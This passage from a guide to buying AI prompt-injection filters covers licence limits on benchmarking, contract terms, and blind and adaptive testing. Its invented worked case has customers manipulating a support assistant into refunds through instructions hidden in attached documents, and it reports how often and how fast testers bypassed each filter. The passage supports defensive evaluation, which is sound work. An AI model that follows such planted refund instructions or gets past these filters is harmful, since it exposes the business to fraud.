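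The shop should also try 20 varied attacks, written for its own assistant, to catch a product that is badly installed or performs far below its published score. If both products pass, the shop can choose on price.

If the shop later decides to let the assistant issue refunds, the borrowed results will no longer cover its main risk. Before turning the feature on, the shop should write attacks aimed at refunds or find other shops willing to share the work.

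## What must the contract and the purchase process allow?

A buyer can design a fair test and then find that the vendor's licence forbids part of it. Licence terms often apply as soon as someone starts using a product. Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025), for example, binds even those who only evaluate a product. The bank should therefore agree its right to test with the vendor before it opens a trial account or sends any cases.

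### Licences that restrict benchmarks

The best-known restriction is the DeWitt clause, which bars customers from publishing benchmark results without the vendor's permission. In 1982, David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues compared several databases and found Oracle's very slow, according to eWeek. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) says Oracle responded by banning customers from publishing benchmarks of its database. Many software companies adopted similar clauses, although Databricks has dropped its own.

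Palo Alto Networks' licence forbids customers from disclosing or publishing "any benchmark, performance or comparison tests" that they run on its products. The licence doesn't forbid running the tests, so the bank could still compare products for its own use, but it couldn't safely share the results with other banks. A breach could be expensive, because the licence's usual cap on each side's liability ($1 million or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater) doesn't apply to breaches of these restrictions.

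Vendors that specialise in AI security have similar terms. Under HiddenLayer's *End User License Agreement* (2026), "results of any tests or usages carried out by Licensee" count as HiddenLayer's confidential information. Mindgard's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), which covers automated red teaming, gives Mindgard ownership of the findings. The customer may not share even a summary without consent, unless the law requires it or someone needs the findings to fix a weakness.

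Some vendors let buyers compare products. CrowdStrike's home-use terms for one product ban competitive benchmarking but allow comparisons for an employer's "legitimate purchase evaluation decisions". The bank could ask every vendor for that exception and for the right to share the results with named buyers.

### Two court cases

In 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewalls, including one from Network Associates, the company behind McAfee antivirus software. Network Associates had refused permission for the review. When its product did badly, the company protested, quoting the "rules and regulations" on many of its disks and its download page. These barred customers from publishing reviews or disclosing benchmark results without the company's consent.

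New York's attorney general sued the company and won in January 2003. The decision, FindLaw's *People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, was based on the notice's wording. The licence agreement in the box contained no such ban and described itself as the entire agreement, so customers might have thought the "rules and regulations" came from the government. The court banned the notice as deceptive and ordered the company to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before restricting reviews or tests again. It put off setting the penalty until the company had counted the copies it sold. The company said it would appeal, according to FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question*.

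The ruling is little help to a buyer whose contract clearly bans benchmarking. But Network Associates' replacement wording is a useful model. The company asked testers only to confirm with it that they had the right product and the current version, which protects a vendor from an unfair test without giving it a veto.

The second case involved NSS Labs, the testing company described earlier. In 2016 CrowdStrike paid it to privately test Falcon, a product that protects computers from attack. CrowdStrike was unhappy with the tests and ended the arrangement. NSS Labs then tested Falcon for a public report, using a copy it got through another company, Constellation. In February 2017 CrowdStrike sued to stop NSS Labs from publishing the results at a conference a few days later.

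In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block NSS Labs' report. He found no trade secrets in it and reasoned that CrowdStrike could publicly rebut any errors. He also cited a 2016 federal law that voids form-contract terms that restrict customers' assessments of a product's performance. A bank that negotiates its own contract may not be able to rely on that law.

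CrowdStrike's standard terms barred customers from giving outsiders access and doing "any competitive analysis". The judge noted that, if CrowdStrike's allegations were true, it was Constellation that had broken its contract. A buyer that lends its account to an outside tester or another bank takes the same risk.

NSS Labs published the report but retracted it in May 2019 as part of a confidential settlement. In a statement quoted in Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019), NSS Labs apologised and said the product "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". A settlement statement is weaker evidence than an independent review. Still, a buyer can easily avoid such a dispute by having the vendor confirm the version and settings in writing when the configuration is frozen.

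### Permission to attack

A test of a security product looks like an attack, and vendors reserve the right to cut attackers off. HiddenLayer may suspend a customer after an unusual spike in use if it suspects fraud or if the traffic is seriously impairing the software. A holdout sent in one burst could look like such a spike. Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024) allow the company to suspend access if it detects a threat or attack on its systems.

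The bank's assistant probably runs on another company's model in a third company's data centre, and either company may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. The bank therefore needs their permission as well as the filter vendors'. Mindgard makes the customer responsible for getting consent from model providers and hosts before testing starts. The bank should run its tests from a separate account so that a suspension doesn't take its live assistant offline.

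### The terms a buyer needs

| Term | What to ask for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to attack | Written consent from the vendor, model provider and host, naming the accounts and dates | Any of them could stop the test halfway |
| No retention or training | Deletion of all test cases after the run, including copies held by the vendor's suppliers | A vendor that keeps the cases can fit its product to them |
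| Version identification | The version of the model, rules and settings, recorded with every verdict | The result applies only to the version tested |
| Notice of updates | Thirty days for a new detection model or threshold, and same-day notice of urgent fixes | An update can change the catch rate or the false-alarm rate |
| Scores and logs | The score, verdict and time for every case, in a form the bank can export | The bank needs them to compare products and set thresholds |
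| Right to share results | Permission to show them to named buyers, auditors and outside testers, after the vendor has had two weeks to comment | Buyers can't split the cost of a test if they can't share its results |
| Disclosure of flaws | Prompt warning of serious bypasses that others find, and freedom to report flaws to the model's developer | Attackers may already be using them |

The data term needs careful drafting, because a promise about "customer data" may not cover everything in the test. Palo Alto Networks classifies the malicious files and policy violations its products detect separately, as "Systems Data", so the promise could exclude the attacks a product catches.

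HiddenLayer's end-user licence allows it to use customers' data to improve its software. Its *Master Terms* (2026), which apply when an order form refers to them, contain a narrower permission but also let the company exploit data that can't be linked to a person or device. An attack written with invented customers might qualify, so the bank could lose control of its holdout by using synthetic cases to protect its customers' privacy. Gray Swan may use inputs and outputs to develop its service unless the customer agrees otherwise. The simplest solution is a sentence in the contract that names the test cases and rules out any use except running the test.

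Contracts can also restrict which cases the bank may send. HiddenLayer's end-user licence bars personal financial data unless the documentation requires it or the company agrees in writing. Without that agreement, the bank couldn't use real customer messages to measure false alarms.

Buyers need to know which version they are testing even before the purchase. According to HiddenLayer's licence, trial services "are not at the level of performance or compatibility" of products on general sale. A buyer that tests a trial version may therefore be measuring a different product from the one it would buy, and should ask to test the commercial version, under a short paid contract if necessary.

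Vendors have a good argument against long notice periods, because a customer waiting 30 days for a fix is exposed for 30 days. The table therefore separates urgent fixes from changes to the model or threshold. When the model or threshold changes, the bank could also ask to stay on the old version until it has retested.

Reports of flaws need their own confidentiality terms. Under HiddenLayer's licence, comments that identify "potential errors and improvements" are feedback, which the company may use freely and need not keep confidential. If the bank described a working attack in an ordinary support message, it might lose control over who learned of it.

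### From requirements to acceptance

1. The bank writes its requirements and pass marks before it speaks to vendors. IMDA compares such thresholds to "the passing mark" of an exam and says each organisation has to set its own, because no universal one suits every application.

2. It draws up a shortlist and sends each vendor the test terms. A vendor that won't accept them drops out. Some will, since most of the commercial vendors that Palit and Woods found offered no free trial.

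3. It signs the test agreements, then runs the blind test and the trial with adaptive attackers. Lakera points buyers to public collections of attacks and offers its own evaluation datasets and scripts. These are useful for configuring the product, but the holdout should contain neither.

4. It rejects every product that fails a safety requirement and ranks the rest.

5. It tries the winner on a small share of live traffic. With 5% of the bank's 10,000 daily messages, a four-week pilot covers 14,000. If the product raises 19 or fewer false alarms, the bank has good evidence that the rate is below its 0.2% limit. At one attack per 10,000 messages, the pilot would include only one or two real attacks, so it can't confirm the catch rate.

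6. It accepts the product if the pilot confirms the false-alarm rate, the delay and the staff time spent on alerts. Only then does the main contract start.

Standard trial terms can interfere with the pilot. HiddenLayer forbids production use of trial services without written permission and may end a trial at any time. Under Guardrails AI's *Terms of Use* (2025), a pilot lasts until the customer's promotional credits run out or a subscription begins, and the evaluation licence then automatically becomes a commercial one. A large test could use up the credits early, so the bank should agree in advance on when the pilot ends and what happens afterwards.

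The acceptance terms should include the measured results, because standard warranties cover much less. Palo Alto Networks warrants that its subscriptions will perform materially as its published specifications describe, but not that they will stop every threat. HiddenLayer measures errors against its documentation, which excludes marketing materials, so a catch rate in a brochure may give the buyer no rights.

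Few vendors will guarantee a catch rate, reasonably, because attackers keep changing their methods. The right to end the contract without penalty after a failed retest is a fairer request than damages for every missed attack.

### Keeping a low price from hiding a safety failure

Many purchasing teams give each bid a weighted score. Suppose the bank requires a catch rate of 80% and gives safety a weight of 40%, with 30% each for price and features:

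| | Safety (catch rate) | Price | Features | Weighted score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Product A | 85 | 50 | 60 | 67.0 |
| Product B | 55 | 95 | 80 | 74.5 |

Product B wins even though it misses nearly half of the attacks. The bank should instead treat safety requirements as pass or fail, and score price and features only for products that pass. If none passes, the bank buys nothing or starts a new round with different requirements and a new holdout. Raising the weight for safety would also reverse this result, but a cheaper rival could still make up for poor safety with its price next time.

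Too many pass marks can eliminate every product by chance. If a good product has an 80% chance of meeting each of four independent pass marks, it has only a 41% chance of meeting all four. The bank should set only a few, perhaps for the false-alarm rate, the overall catch rate and the catch rate for redirected payments. It should also test enough cases that a good product would rarely miss any of these marks.

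The bank can estimate how much more to pay for a safer product among those that pass. At 10,000 messages a day and one attack per 10,000, it faces 365 attacks a year. A product that catches five percentage points more of them stops about 18 more. If each attack would have cost $5,000, the bank could justify paying up to about $91,000 more a year for that product. If the model would have resisted 90% of those attacks anyway, the difference is worth only about $9,000 a year.

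### What official and industry guidance asks for

Guidance for AI buyers often tells them to collect documents, but buyers of safety tools need measurements. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, covers 18 control areas. For audit and assurance, it mainly tells customers to obtain a provider's audit report or certification, look for gaps that affect them and raise any concerns. It also tells customers to confirm that the provider's fixes address the customer's own risks. It mentions red teaming and other tests as ways for providers to check those fixes, but sets no test or pass mark for the customer.

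Under IMDA's voluntary guidance, an organisation identifies its risks, sets thresholds, tests the whole application and then its components, including filters, and compares the results with the thresholds.

In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to write contracts that permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data to train commercial AI models without the agency's explicit consent. A private buyer can ask for the same term.

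A bank that followed only the audit guidance could have every recommended document and still not know its filter's catch rate. The documents are still worth collecting, because a test won't show how a vendor stores data or who can read it.

### Retesting after a change

HiddenLayer's master terms allow the company to update or modify its product during the subscription. This is normal for a cloud service, but last year's test results may not apply to the current version.

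Medical laboratories have a routine for this problem. When a US laboratory buys an approved test kit, it must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy and precision before it reports any patient's result. It must also check that the manufacturer's normal ranges suit its own patients. If it modifies the kit, it must establish the performance itself, which takes more work. Once the kit is in use, the laboratory regularly runs control samples with known results to catch changes in performance before they affect patients.

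The bank's equivalent of a control sample is a fixed check set of perhaps 200 cases that it runs every day. The best cases are ones that scored just above or just below the threshold, because a change in the product will usually alter those verdicts first. If an update changes the verdict on 2% of such cases, a set of 200 has a 98% chance of showing at least one changed verdict. If the product's verdicts vary from run to run, the bank should first measure how many normally change in a day.

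The check set can show that something has changed, but not whether the product has got better or worse. For that, the bank needs fresh attacks, ideally from the batch it held back during the original test.

Suppose the product caught 85% of attacks when the bank bought it. After an update, the bank runs 100 unused attacks and treats 77 or fewer catches as a failure. The product has only about a 2% chance of failing if it is as good as before, and about a 95% chance if its catch rate has dropped to 70%. A drop to 80% would usually go unnoticed, so the bank also needs to run a larger test from time to time. A reserve of 400 attacks would cover four of the 100-attack retests.

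| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes its detection model, rules or threshold | The check set, then fresh attacks and harmless messages |
| Verdicts on the check set change without notice | The same, after asking the vendor what changed |
| The bank changes its assistant's model or instructions | Attacks and ordinary tasks, with and without the product |
| The assistant gets a new tool or permission | New attacks aimed at that tool |
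| The number of alerts rises or falls sharply | A labelled sample of flagged and passed messages |
| A real attack gets through | Other ways of exploiting the same weakness |
| The contract is due for renewal | The full blind test, with a new holdout |

The Cloud Security Alliance similarly recommends independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes, and lists new models and security incidents among the triggers.

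The contract should say what follows a failed retest. For example, it might give the vendor 30 days to fix the product, then let the bank test it again on new attacks and leave if it fails. The bank should also start its renewal test about three months before the contract ends, because configuration takes two weeks, testing and review take several more, and the bank may have to give notice if it decides to leave. Mindgard's fixed-term subscriptions, for instance, renew for another year unless one side gives at least 30 days' notice.

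## What does a complete evaluation look like?

Quillmoor is an invented broadband company. Its support assistant handles 200,000 messages a day, reads the documents that customers attach, and can issue refunds. Over the past quarter, Quillmoor's fraud team traced about 20 refunds a day, averaging $300, to customers who had manipulated the assistant. The company wants a filter that blocks such messages and passes the customer to a human agent, and it has three products on its shortlist. (The products, prices and test results below are invented too, except where a source is named.)

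Quillmoor sets its pass marks before it sees any data. A filter may flag at most 0.5% of harmless messages and must catch at least 80% of static attacks. The whole 95% interval for each rate has to meet the mark, so with 3,000 harmless messages and 400 attacks, a filter passes if it raises at most 7 false alarms and catches at least 336 attacks.

The marks come from a rough calculation. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the filter would wrongly block 1,000 messages a day, which Quillmoor estimates would cost $4 each, or $4,000 in total. Catching 80% of the fraud would prevent losses of $4,800 a day, so a filter that only just met both marks would barely be worth having.

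If more than one product passes, Quillmoor will choose the one that takes longest to bypass in the adaptive trial. It will decide on price only if the trial shows no clear difference between them.

### The plan

| Work | Cases | People | Weeks | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Write the pass marks, labelling policy and analysis plan, and sign test agreements | – | Security lead, lawyer | 1–2 | $8,000 |
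| Collect harmless messages, disguise personal details and label them | 9,000 (3,000 each for development, holdout and reserve) | Two labellers | 1–4 | $14,400 |
| Write attacks, label them and check that they work without a filter | 980 (100 for development, 440 each for holdout and reserve) | Three writers, one checker | 1–5 | $40,800 |
| Build a test copy of the assistant and a daily check set | 200 development cases | Two engineers | 4–5 | $12,000 |
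| Help vendors configure their products, then freeze them | Development set | One engineer | 6–7 | $8,000 |
| Run the holdout and recheck the attacks | 3,440 per product | One engineer, holdout keeper | 8 | $4,000 |
| Run the adaptive trial | 20 attempts per product, and 20 with no filter | Four testers, one blind grader | 8–9 | $17,600 |
| Analyse the results and decide | – | One analyst, four deciders | 10 | $8,000 |
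| Pilot the winner on 5% of traffic | About 140,000 live messages | Two reviewers | 11–12 | $4,000 |
| Pay for short test contracts | – | Three vendors | – | $3,000 |
| Total | | | 12 | $119,800 |

The labour costs are based on guesses of $100 an hour and 20 minutes to write each usable attack, which a buyer should replace with its own figures. Each attack has its own wording and method, so Quillmoor can treat the attacks as independent. The holdout includes 40 spare attacks in case some don't work.

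Running the filters costs almost nothing by comparison. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) prices content filters at $0.15 per 1,000 text units. A unit holds up to 1,000 characters, so 3,440 short cases would cost about 50 cents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists a European price of about €0.26 per 1,000 units. At that price, screening all of Quillmoor's traffic would cost about €52 a day.

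Twelve weeks is fairly quick. SecureIQLab scheduled almost 16 weeks for its public test of AI filters, including four for disputes and retests.

The plan's one weakness is its small holdout. A filter with a true false-alarm rate of 0.2% would have only a 74% chance of raising 7 or fewer false alarms in 3,000 messages. Quillmoor could have labelled another 3,000 messages for the holdout for only about $4,800, which would have increased that chance to 98%.

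### An update during the trial

An update is much more likely to arrive during the adaptive trial, which takes days, than during the holdout run. Quillmoor's engineer therefore runs the check set every morning of the trial. On ordinary mornings, no product changes more than one of its 200 verdicts. Under the plan, four or more changes are a sign of an update. On the third morning, Product A changes 11 verdicts, although its version number is the same.

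For a less consistent product, 11 changes might be normal variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites research in which repeated runs of the same version of a language model differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. At 7.0%, 14 changes in 200 would be normal.

Vendors routinely update their tools. Lapine (2026) announced that CrowdStrike's detector for malicious prompts now combines several models and that customers will get the change automatically. AWS also updates its guardrails automatically and recommends that customers keep testing them.

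Some vendors let customers choose when to update. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* explains how to lock a filter to one version or follow a label such as "Latest", which moves to new versions as they appear. According to the *Model Armor release notes*, "Latest" moved to version 4 on 18 September 2026. A buyer following that label mid-test would have been testing a different filter from that day on.

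A version number may not be enough to identify a product, though. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists changes in September and November 2026 under version 4. A model's name is even less reliable. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) gave language models the same investment decisions a year apart, changing only details about the startups' founders. One model was still available under its old name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. Facchini recommends recording a version for every response and repeating an audit whenever the model changes.

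Buyers have more control over software they run themselves. Lakera's *Changelog* (2026) lists the packaged release of 26 February as version 2.0.461. A buyer could record that number and use the same copy for the whole test.

Under Quillmoor's plan, the testers stop attacking Product A while the engineer calls its vendor. The vendor has moved all its customers to a new detection model and overlooked its promise to keep Quillmoor on the old one. It restores the frozen version that afternoon, and all 200 verdicts return to what they were.

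The update could have arrived at any time since the previous morning's check, so the team discards the five attempts one tester has made on Product A since then. The tester repeats them later with new goals, but by then has had some practice against Product A, which may make it look slightly weaker than it is. The team keeps the holdout results because the check set showed no unusual changes just before or just after that run.

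If the vendor hadn't been able to restore the old version, Quillmoor would have tested the new one on the reserve cases and restarted its part of the trial. Quillmoor's earlier results wouldn't describe the new version, which might well be better. *RADE* (2026), which proposes measuring the share of outcomes that change after an update, points out that some of these changes are improvements.

AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016) warns that testers can't truly freeze a product that relies on its vendor's servers. It recommends testing products at the same time, because vendors whose products are tested later have more time to add protection. For long tests, it suggests recording the product version at the start and end.

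### Forty attacks that don't work

After the holdout run, the keeper sends all 440 attacks to the assistant again without a filter, and 40 fail. Those 40 had worked when the checker tried the original files, but the script that loaded them into the test had cut off the ends of their attached documents, which contained the instructions to issue a refund.

Following the plan, the keeper removes any attack that fails this second check from every product's results, however the product handled it. The keeper does this before anyone sees the scores, and 400 attacks remain.

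If Quillmoor had included the 40 broken cases, it would have rejected Products A and C for correctly not flagging harmless documents. Product A flagged 4 of the 40 and Product C flagged 7, so Product A's catch rate would have fallen from 85.0% to 78.2% and Product C's from 86.5% to 80.2%, both too low to pass.

AMTSO's draft guidelines for agent security products note that such cases may still be useful as controls. Product B flagged 22 of the 40, which suggests it often reacts to something other than the attack.

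Professional testers also find bad cases after a test. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes a test of 21 vendors' antivirus products on about 38,000 malicious files. Vendors disputed 38 files, and the laboratory accepted 25 of the disputes. It also removed some files before any vendor complained. The disputes didn't affect the rankings, but those 25 files were less than 0.1% of the total, whereas Quillmoor lost 9% of its attacks.

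### The report to the deciders

The four deciders receive this page before they learn the products' names or prices:

> **Blind test results for the support assistant's filters**
>
> The test team recommends Product A if it passes a two-week pilot on 5% of traffic.
>
> | | Product A | Product B | Product C |
> |---|---:|---:|---:|
> | False alarms in 3,000 harmless messages | 6 | 54 | 5 |
> | False-alarm rate (95% interval) | 0.20% (0.07–0.43%) | 1.8% (1.4–2.3%) | 0.17% (0.05–0.39%) |
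> | Expected false blocks a day | 150–870 | 2,700–4,700 | 110–780 |
> | Attacks caught, of 400 | 340 | 372 | 346 |
> | Catch rate (95% interval) | 85.0% (81–88%) | 93.0% (90–95%) | 86.5% (83–90%) |
> | Meets both pass marks | Yes | No | Yes |
> | Bypassed within an hour | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
> | Median time to a bypass | 48 minutes | Over 60 minutes | 9 minutes |
> | Delay for the slowest 5% of messages | 0.2 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
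>
> Product B blocks too many ordinary customers. Products A and C meet both pass marks, and their static test results are too close to separate them. All four testers got past Product C faster than Product A. With no filter, they succeeded in all 20 attempts, in a median time of three minutes.
>
> The harmless messages are a random sample from six weeks of traffic. Quillmoor's staff wrote the attacks, and every attack counted here works on the assistant when it has no filter.
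>
> The team dropped 40 attacks because a loading error had made them harmless. It also repeated five attempts on Product A after an unannounced update.
>
> The results cover English and Spanish text, the assistant's current model and the frozen version of each product. Attackers who adapt will get past these filters more often than the attacks in the static test did.

AMTSO's draft lists the minimum a test report should contain, including product versions and settings, and results for each category of attack. Quillmoor puts these in an appendix. Because the versions and settings could reveal the vendors, they stay sealed until the deciders have ranked the products.

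### The decision

Product B catches the most attacks, but its false blocks would cost about $14,400 a day, while it would prevent about $5,600 of fraud a day. Its vendor would probably suggest a higher threshold, which the buyer can test using the saved scores. At the lowest threshold that gives 7 or fewer false alarms, Product B catches 292 of the 400 attacks, or 73%. It still fails, even though choosing the threshold on the test cases themselves favours it.

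Similarly, Shire and Kim found no threshold at which the detectors they trained kept false alarms on harmless look-alikes to 10% and F1 at 0.95 or higher. About a third of the harmless prompts that the detectors blocked scored above 0.9, so even a high threshold would have blocked many of them.

Products A and C performed about equally in the static test. Product A caught 22 attacks that Product C missed, and Product C caught 28 that Product A missed, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.4). The adaptive trial shows a clear difference between them, though four testers are too few to estimate its size precisely. The deciders rank Product A first and Product C second.

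The deciders then learn that Product A costs $90,000 a year and Product C costs $60,000, and one asks whether Product C would be better value. That depends on how many fraudsters would keep trying. Product A withstood 9 of the 20 hour-long attempts, and Product C withstood only one. On these figures, Product A is the better buy if persistent fraudsters cause more than about 18% of the losses. Of the 40 cases the fraud team has investigated in detail, 14 (35%) involved a customer who had tried at least three times. Three tries are much less than an hour's work, so this is weak evidence, but it gives the deciders no reason to change their ranking.

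They record the following decision:

> Quillmoor will buy Product A at the tested threshold if the upper end of the interval for its false-alarm rate in the pilot is at most 0.5%. The contract must let Quillmoor stay on the tested version until it has tested the next one, and leave if a new version fails. Testers got past Product A in more than half of their attempts, so after three blocked messages from an account, the assistant will stop issuing refunds to it until a staff member has reviewed the account. Quillmoor rejects Product B. It will approach Product C's vendor if Product A fails the pilot.

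In the pilot, Product A raises 301 false alarms in 140,000 messages. Treating the messages as independent, Quillmoor narrows its range for the expected number of false blocks from 150–870 a day to about 380–480, and signs the contract.

### Two weeks and one engineer

A smaller company might have one engineer for ten working days, which would cost about $8,000 at the same rate. Lakera's guide allows two to four weeks for a full trial of its filter, including development work, so testing two products in ten days is realistic but tight.

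| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Write the pass marks and agree test terms with two vendors |
| 2–5 | Collect 4,000 of the company's own messages and disguise personal details, then write 50 varied attacks and check that they work without a filter |
| 6–7 | Set each threshold on 1,000 of the messages, with the vendors' help |
| 8 | Freeze both products, run the other 3,000 messages and the attacks, and read every flagged message |
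| 9 | Spend three hours trying to get past each product |
| 10 | Recheck the attacks, write one page and decide |

The engineer should use fewer attacks rather than fewer harmless messages, which take little time to check and can reveal very large differences between products. Liu found that fifteen detectors flagged anywhere from none to 93% of the harmless tool outputs in τ-bench. Using public attacks instead of writing new ones would save about two days, but the ranking might not hold for the attacks the company faces.

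The engineer can reject a filter that catches 33 or fewer of the 50 attacks, because the upper end of its interval is below 80%. A filter that really catches half of such attacks would score that low 99% of the time.

The shorter test can't support most of the other claims that Quillmoor could make:

| Claim | Quillmoor's test | Two-week test |
|---|---|---|
| The filter flags at most 0.5% of the company's harmless messages | Yes, with 7 or fewer false alarms | Yes, on the same condition, but only one person has judged the flags |
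| It catches at least 80% of the attacks the company expects | Yes, with 336 of 400 | Only with 46 of 50, which a filter with a true rate of 85% would manage about one time in nine |
| It catches more attacks than its rival | For gaps of about 7 points or more | For gaps of about 18 points or more |
| It slows down a persistent attacker | Roughly | No |
| The people judging the results didn't know the products | Yes | No |
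| It still works after an update | After a run on the reserve cases | No, because there is no reserve |

(The gaps are the smallest that each test would have an 80% chance of detecting if the two products disagreed on a quarter of the attacks.)

If the engineer gets past a filter within three hours, the company knows that someone can get past it quickly. If the engineer fails, the company has learned little, because a more skilled attacker might succeed in minutes. The company should therefore limit what a successful attack could cost, for example by having a person approve every refund above $50.
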